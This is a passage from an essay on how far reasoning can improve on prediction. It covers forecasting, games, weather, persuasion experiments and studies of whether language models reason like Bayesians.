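The "true chance" also depends on how well a forecaster can tell cases apart. If half of these events have a chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, someone who says 0.7 for all of them is perfectly calibrated and seems to have reached the limit of 0.21. But a forecaster who understands the evidence well enough to separate the two groups gets an average of 0.17. The best human record on a task is therefore only an upper bound on the irreducible uncertainty.

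### Games

Chess and Go are the easiest cases for a better reasoner because both players can see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since.

The blogger Scott Alexander uses handicaps to estimate the distance in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. When machines first overtook people, a head start of one pawn was enough to put the human back in front. The machine can now give away about 2.4 pawns. On his figures, three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. (He admits that he knows nothing about chess.)

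In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of human play had stayed roughly level for decades but rose after programs surpassed human players. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves became better.

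Both machines and people proved able to play much better than professionals had during that long plateau before 2016, so the plateau was not a sign that professionals were near the limit of the game. Some of the human improvement may come from memorising the machines' openings, but even so, people were capable of playing better moves than the ones professionals had spent decades choosing.

### Patients and families

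In the review by William Grove and colleagues, formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the comparisons and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on how the reviewers counted. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview with the person being assessed.

Experts make some of their errors because they are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinicians' own diagnoses of psychiatric patients, and found that the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained only the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence, but was more accurate because it applied those weights the same way every time.

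A gain of 10% is modest compared with the gap in chess, but these were simple formulas, and a cleverer method might extract more from the same information. The Fragile Families Challenge put this to the test. Its organisers gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, covering a child's life from birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at the age of 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method they liked, and many used machine learning. The organisers scored them by

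R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for every family)

Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Converted by taking square roots, these scores mean that the typical error was about 11% smaller for the first two outcomes, and about 2.5% smaller for the other four, than if the teams had guessed the average. A basic statistical model with four variables did nearly as well.

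This is good evidence that more sophisticated analysis of a fixed set of data can achieve very little, but it doesn't rule out a reasoner who could do better with the same data. The teams could see the outcomes for only about half of the families, so they had far more variables than examples. Any method would then struggle to find a subtle pattern unless it started with a good prior. The data also came from surveys several years apart, which miss most of what happens in a child's life. Better records might make the outcomes much more predictable, but by improving the evidence rather than the reasoning.

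### Weather

Weather forecasters have excellent data and understand the physics, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow. If every error doubled in two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would add about 20 days of useful forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz realised in the 1960s that extra precision probably helps less than this, because smaller errors grow faster. If the last doubling takes two days, the one before it one day, the one before that half a day and so on, the doublings can never take more than four days in total, however small the original error. The real doubling times are different, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

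That limit has left plenty of room for improvement. Forecasts have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

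Machine learning has also led some researchers to question the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that a machine-learning model could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead if they first adjusted its starting conditions. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which no forecaster can know in advance. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that a similar model failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. Its results would wrongly imply that the weather is predictable indefinitely, so it can't be used to test whether the butterfly effect limits forecasts.

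Sotala uses weather to suggest that a subject that looks hopelessly unpredictable to people today might look less so to a more capable reasoner. Before modern meteorology, forecasting was mostly guesswork and people had hardly any reliable signs to go on. The evidence became useful once forecasters had the theories and instruments to use it.

### Can thinking alone improve prediction?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that it can't do so by much. His target is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and soon leaves people far behind. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

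rate of improvement = effort / resistance to improvement

If effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But improvements may get harder to find once the machine has made the easy ones. If resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, so going from 20 to 40 on some scale takes twice as long as going from 10 to 20.

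To find out how strong the resistance is, Benthall looks at prediction, which nearly every other skill relies on. He thinks a Bayesian predictor can improve in four ways:

1. It can calculate its credences more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It could do with a better prior, but a prior is whatever the predictor believes before seeing the data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
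4. It can get better data, which requires dealing with the outside world and not just thinking.

The fourth point is right. No amount of thought can replace evidence that the camera didn't record, as the falling apple illustrated. The first two, like other arguments from a theoretical maximum, don't show how far away the maximum is. The third is true of an ideal reasoner, which has already considered every hypothesis. A physical reasoner hasn't, so it can improve its credences just by thinking about old data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

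Benthall concedes that his argument isn't decisive, although he claims in his abstract to reject the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The argument is also about what a machine can do by modifying itself. If the machine's owners keep supplying faster chips and more data, the two most important restrictions in the argument no longer apply.

### Are people near the limit in forecasting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people are already close to the limit on many real-world tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading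 people to act against their own self-interest.

Current forecasting results for humans and AI are close and hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores language models on questions about future events. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 early in 2026 on questions taken from prediction markets, and the best AI had 0.059. The difference of 0.02 is larger than it sounds, because if the superforecasters' credences had been exactly right, the AI's would typically have been off by about 14 percentage points.

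A later update put an AI system ahead on the market questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so a high score may just mean that a model has copied the market. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters made their predictions two years ago and on different questions. These objections are fair, even though the company has an interest in the answer. But the comparison may also be unfair to the AI systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* complained that it set a single model against the median of a group, which cancels out much of the noise in individual forecasts.

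The forecasting site Metaculus lets people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. An AI system later won a seasonal Cup for the first time. But each Cup has only about 50 questions, so a slightly worse forecaster will quite often beat a better one. In July 2026 Alexander estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a scale where Metaculus's professional forecasters score 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner (2026) extends a similar trend line and projects that AI will match superforecasters around December 2026.

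So nobody has yet shown that AI meaningfully outperforms trained teams, and the prediction about forecasting still stands. It would stand even if AI matched those teams, but if people really are near the limit, AI should stop improving soon after it catches up.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most things people want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he co-wrote, compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models for sports results and film revenues. The markets' errors were only about 3% to 6% smaller than the models'.

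Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and player drafts to match teams evenly, because nobody would watch a game with an obvious winner. In the sports data, skilled forecasting improved the Brier score by only 0.04 compared with forecasting 50% every time. On Metaculus, the professionals improve on that baseline by 0.13, so there is clearly more to know about world politics than about football results. These scores don't show how much remains to be known. From several rough analogies, including the chess handicap, Alexander estimates that when a market's forecast is 50%, the best possible AI would on average assign a probability of 54% to 62% to the actual outcome.

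Individual opinions change much more than that average suggests. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 64% half the time and 36% the other half will, on average, have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. To average 62%, the forecasts would have to be around 75% and 25%. Alexander warns that his numbers are approximate and that he relied on AI for some of the arithmetic, so they are useful mainly for showing what a limited improvement might look like.

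Sotala is more optimistic about how far reasoning could improve beyond the human level. He notes that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other volunteers predicted events 100 days away, although they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. Working in teams also helped, even though members had to read much of the same material separately and could share what they learned only by writing it down. An AI system could follow many lines of inquiry at once without those obstacles. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps, and an AI system could run larger ones.

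The comparison with superforecasters shows that ordinary forecasters were well below the limit, but not that superforecasters are too. Sotala accepts that the size of any further advantage is unclear. His argument is strongest against the view that the difficulty of long-range prediction must already have stopped human progress.

Even if Reeves is right about forecasting, we could conclude little from that about other abilities. He expects AI to far surpass people at most things, and compares judging it by its forecasting to judging a machine by whether it can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

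### Persuasion

The evidence fits the second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

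Compared with the control group, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The AI systems raised it by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their average to 9.7, still about four points behind the AI.

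In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

This may not falsify the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest, and someone who gives 20 pence to charity may be glad to have done so. But they made the prediction because they thought trained people were already near the limit, and that looks wrong for written conversations. *ai is not normal technology*, a forum post, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact. On that view,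 a failed prediction about persuasion would not refute the thesis.

The AI's advantage seems to have come more from speed than from better judgment about what to say. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of factual claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. An AI's lead might therefore be smaller in speech, since a person talking at 150 words a minute says about 240 words in 95 seconds.

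Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### When small gains add up

A more accurate credence is useful only if it changes what someone does. If you take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, you will take it whether you think the chance is 60% or 70%. In many single decisions, a slightly better reasoner would do what people already do.

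In repeated bets, though, a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference. Suppose each bet is at even odds on an event with a true chance of 55%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has no reason to bet, although their Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than that of someone who knows the true chance. The person who knows can stake a tenth of their current money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run. After 1,000 bets, they will typically have about 150 times what they started with.

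One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At the odds above, that 57,000-fold increase would take about 2,200 successive bets, or ten a day. If the story is true, the AI could have been only slightly better than the market on each question, because it could find and place far more bets than a person.

Competition can magnify small differences in the same way. A chess player who avoids a losing mistake on 95% of moves has only a 13% chance of playing 40 moves without making one, while a player who avoids it on 99% of moves has a 67% chance. This helps explain why machines whose moves are only slightly better on average can win nearly every game.

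But an advantage in a market lasts only until others have it too. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat his return, the founder said no. His AI had already made most of the easy money on Kalshi, and people with similar systems had begun competing for the rest.

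## Do artificial systems fall short in the same ways?

Most of the evidence about limited minds comes from humans, and AI systems provide a second case. If AI systems make the same mistakes as people despite their different materials and history, the cause may be a constraint that every limited mind faces. If they don't, the cause more likely lies in human brains or human lives.

Results from language models are hard to interpret, though, because these neural networks learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. A model that rates Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller may simply have learned the mistake from human writing, and one that answers correctly may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment.

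### Copied, shared or the machine's own

If a model copied an error from people, models trained without human text shouldn't make it, and models trained on human text should go wrong on the same problems as people and in the same direction. If the error comes from a constraint that people and machines share, such as too little computation, it should appear even in models trained without human text and shrink when a model can compute for longer. If the error comes from how engineers train the model, it should change when the training changes, and people may not make it.

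Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained networks on artificial texts they had designed. The networks' degrees of belief were incoherent at first, so incoherence can arise without any human mistakes to copy. The incoherence gradually diminished as the networks trained further on texts they had generated themselves. This doesn't show that such a network would develop specifically human errors, like the one about Linda.

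The best candidate for a flaw of the machine's own comes from Thomas McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). By Bayes' theorem, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input given output) × P(output)

A cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how probable the decoded sentence is. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. This difference would hardly affect a person decoding with a pencil. However, a Bayesian who couldn't read the letters reliably would also favor probable sentences, so GPT-4's underlying fault may be that it reads the letters unreliably, and favoring probable sentences may be a sensible response to that.

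Other errors are harder to classify. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) finds that models, like people, reason better when the logical conclusion is also believable. Models may have copied this tendency from people, but any reasoner that usually benefits from its knowledge of the world might show the same tendency. The paper suggests that models might need something like the formal education that seems to help people reason more consistently.

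### Do their credences fit together?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about the weather in England and about political events. They combined the answers into sums that must come to zero for any coherent reasoner, such as

P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0

In people's answers to such questions, sums with one more positive term than negative terms come out above zero, and those with two more come out about twice as far above. The Bayesian sampler predicts this. With four samples and one fictitious case on each side, every estimate is on average two thirds of the true probability plus one sixth. The true probabilities cancel out, which leaves one sixth in the sum above and two sixths in a sum with two extra positive terms.

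GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern as people, and the larger models deviated less. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference, so that models and people err for similar reasons. But someone who answered 50% to every question would also produce the pattern, with deviations of 0.5 and 1. Very different reasoners can produce the same deviations, so the deviations are weak evidence of a common cause.

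Daniel Paleka and colleagues later turned the Dutch book argument into a test for AI forecasters. They measured incoherence by arbitrage, the profit a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Because this profit doesn't depend on how the events turn out, researchers can run the test before anyone knows the outcomes.

Newer models do much better. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the questions that 553 Americans had answered about the 2020 presidential election. They ran the model once for each person and told it that person's age, sex, education and home state. People broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of the relevant judgments and GPT-5 in 18.8%. People rated the combination as more probable than both of its parts in 37% of their errors, and GPT-5 did so in 0.5% of its errors. When people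 gave one probability for Trump winning a state and another for Biden winning it, the total differed from 100% by 25 percentage points on average, whereas GPT-5's total was almost always exactly 100%.

GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, which made it easy to keep the two candidates' chances consistent, although people had also answered those questions close together. It may also have known who won. The instructions asked for first impressions, but GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in words before answering. Even so, a model that merely copied people should have made their more extreme errors more often than GPT-5 did.

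*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report is 90% likely to be true if it is careful and 60% likely if it is careless. The report must then have an 81% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6). Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities separately, so that they couldn't see their other answers, and had them judge from the source's record how careful it was. Potash also knew the correct probability for every question.

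| Model | Average incoherence | Average lean | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 0.50 |

These figures are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. A positive lean means the model's direct answer was higher than the one implied by its other answers. The two most coherent models were inconsistent by less than two percentage points on average.

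On questions about whether several claims were all true, Haiku tended to overestimate the probability of the combination relative to its parts, as people do in the Linda problem, but Gemini underestimated it. If language models simply reproduced a human bias, or if every limited reasoner had to share it, Gemini should have overestimated it too.

Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from persistent inconsistencies. GLM and Gemini were equally incoherent on average. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence, but Gemini's errors persisted across wordings. The length of a model's reasoning did not predict how coherent its answers were.

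The last column of the table shows that coherent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were almost perfectly coherent, but they were still about eight points from the truth for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many questions gave only verbal hints such as "usually". Within each model, though, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, so checking for coherence can help find bad answers even when nobody knows the right ones.

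### Can a neural network update like a Bayesian?

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. To find out what transformers can do, researchers train small ones on problems whose exact Bayesian answers can be calculated.

Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After each toss, the network predicts the next one and receives a penalty of −ln a, where a is the probability it gave to the actual result. The exact Bayesian prediction gives the lowest possible average penalty. It matches the Bayesian sampler's formula with one fictitious head and one fictitious tail added to the counts. After three heads in four tosses, the predicted probability of heads is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. Training pushes the network's predictions towards this formula even though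 nobody programs it in.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes work by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who found that the predictions of transformers converge on those of a Bayesian as the networks get bigger. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to fit lines to data. A network trained on few different problems behaved like a Bayesian who was certain that no other problems existed, so it failed on new ones. A network trained on enough different problems could solve new ones that this Bayesian would have ruled out. It did better by departing from the Bayesian ideal for its training data, because that ideal had a bad prior for other problems.

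If the order of some coin tosses carries no information, shuffling them shouldn't change anyone's credences. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, reports that full-sized language models only partly pass such tests, because their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt. Small transformers can do nearly perfect Bayesian updating on simple problems, so this failure probably has more to do with what the large models have learned than with what transformers can do.

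### Teaching a model to be uncertain

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried changing what the models learn. In each of five rounds of their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then finds out which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each of these, a traveller can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible sets of preferences, excluding the traveller who has none.

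With so few possibilities, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. It starts with all 624 possible travellers equally likely, and each choice raises the probability of those who would have made it. On new sets of flights, it picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, while guessing would be right a third of the time. The remaining errors after five rounds can't be avoided with that prior and only five choices to learn from.

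People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47% over the extra rounds, more than most of the eight language models did. The version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 37% both times, and the best model reached 58%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

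Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. After this training, Gemma 2 scored 57% after one round and 76% after five. Its shortfall from the ideal fell from 44 points to 5 although the network was no larger, so nearly nine tenths of the original shortfall was a design gap.

For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate an assistant that knew each traveller's preferences and always recommended the right flight. Surprisingly, this worked less well, and Gemma reached only 61%. This is probably because nobody could know in the first round what the traveller wants, so the perfect answers depend on information that isn't in the evidence. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses are often wrong, but they always depend on the evidence in the same way.

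The skill transferred to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which neither kind of training had included, Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% with Bayesian teaching and to 53% with perfect answers. In a simulated online shop with descriptions of real products, Bayesian teaching raised it from 54% to 73%, though training directly on the shop worked better still. An exact Bayesian program would be hard to write for the shop because shoppers might want almost anything, so the model was using the method on a task that the program it learned from couldn't handle.

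When 500 real people chose the flights, the original models did well from the start but did not improve with more rounds. Most people do prefer cheap flights, so the models' prior suited real customers, though it had not suited the artificial ones. The Bayesian-taught models also beat the Bayesian Assistant, which wrongly assumed that all preferences were equally common and that people always followed them.

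Qiu and colleagues left open whether reasoning models would have the same problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested some. They gave models a set of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. They also asked for a series of decisions with different penalties for mistakes, so that they could divide the total loss in two:

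total loss = loss from wrong credences + loss from not acting on those credences

GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning made no errors that led to a loss when problems had no features or only one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also performed perfectly when allowed a lot of reasoning. Some loss appeared with three features and grew with five, mostly because of wrong credences. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made bad decisions even on the simplest problems. Even when given the probabilities, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

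Extra thinking helps a great deal, which fits the idea of a shared constraint, since people also make fewer errors on such problems when they can work through them on paper. But a model could just as well use the extra thinking to correct a habit it had copied, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

Some of the remaining answers scored as errors may also have been reasonable. In the hidden rule, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and the models had to guess this. If two of the five features are present in a new case, the data contain 50 cases with two features. But there are ten possible pairs, so a model that treated each pair separately would have only about five relevant cases. The losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers on the assumption that it mattered which features were present. As in many experiments on people, part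 of the measured gap came from differing assumptions about the problem.

### How much evidence does a machine need?

In these experiments, the machine gets its evidence in a prompt, after extensive training. Its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance, looks very different if we count the training data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimated that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, compares this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) with the tens to hundreds of trillions used to train a leading model. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as the person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. He argues that AI has improved in recent years mainly because companies have added more and better data, and that models have not become much better at learning from it. For each new skill, companies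 hire hundreds of experts to write examples, and a model may attempt a single practice problem thousands of times. Patel also notes that rivals catch up with the best models within months. He thinks this is because they can collect data from a competitor's model but can't copy its training methods so easily. (Methods also spread when researchers publish or change jobs, so the speed of imitation is weaker evidence than he suggests.)

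One objection is that evolution has already trained the child. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. That is too little to hold anything like a trained network, but a good prior can be short enough to fit. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much people depend on their priors. They redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters, and the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

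Children also learn from what they see. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model gets. Counting bits instead can reverse the comparison. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If the second eye adds a fifth to that, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 has received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On this count the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

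I find the larger figure misleading. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and grow up just as intelligent, as Patel points out, so most of it can't be necessary for learning to think. It may still help sighted children learn what words mean, which a model has to work out from text alone.

The brain is also bigger than any current model, if each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter. Bigger networks need less data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for how badly a language model predicts text:

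loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the irreducible uncertainty of the text. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the size term is about 82% of the data term. An infinitely large network would eliminate the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the loss. The network would then need only about 1/8.5 as much data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5. Patel concludes that size can't account for a gap of thousands or millions of times.

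His conclusion holds for language models that already have a sensible balance of size and data, but not for his example of driving. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have collected many lifetimes of driving data. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters, which is about 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. If driving followed the same formula, and the term for network size were nine times the term for data, a network of unlimited size would need about 3,700 times less data to perform as well.

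Machines can also learn from less data by doing more computation. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on some of the others, especially those that require a lot of exploration before any reward.

These corrections make the gap smaller and its size very uncertain, but they don't explain why a model that has already been trained needs so many examples to learn one more skill. People need far fewer. Brains are physical, so current language models also have a shortfall that not every physical system shares.

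### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026 to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. The player gets a series of small games without instructions, has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer moves. People can solve every game, but the best AI score at launch was 0.5%.

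That gap closed quickly. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported a score of 30% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the foundation, reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its context, the information it has in view. With a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, Astra scored 99.9%.

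The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies because it doesn't include features that one of them designed, but the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do. Since the 37-point difference didn't come from a better network, most of the shortfall on the standard harness came from gaps in the design of the system around the model.

The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and the result doesn't refute Patel. The score counts the moves Astra made in each game but not the enormous amount of data it had learned from beforehand. The result shows that a model trained on that much data can learn some unfamiliar games from about as little experience as people need.

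### Uneven minds

A machine can therefore be more coherent than people, equally quick at an unfamiliar game, and far slower to learn a new trade. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can reduce this mix of abilities to a single score without making arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there is no correct way to list or weight the many goals and environments.

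Whether a machine or a person is closer to the ideal can depend on how much each task counts. Suppose a machine is 2 points short of the ideal at combining probabilities and 40 points short at learning from a few examples, while a person is 30 and 20 points short. If the tasks count equally, the machine is on average 21 points short and the person 25, so the machine is closer. If learning counts double, the averages are about 27 and 23, so the person is closer.

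Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single task. A change to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition program confidently mislabel it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs respond consistently to real patterns in images that people can't see, which undercuts critics' claim that these errors prove the programs understand nothing. Similarly, we don't consider people generally unintelligent because they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test, even if we can infer something about a person's.

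Their argument still allows some minds to be better than others overall. A reasoner that does at least as well as another on every task and better on some is better however the tasks are weighted, just as a fast computer is better than a slow one running the same program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from machines. This prediction about future systems doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.
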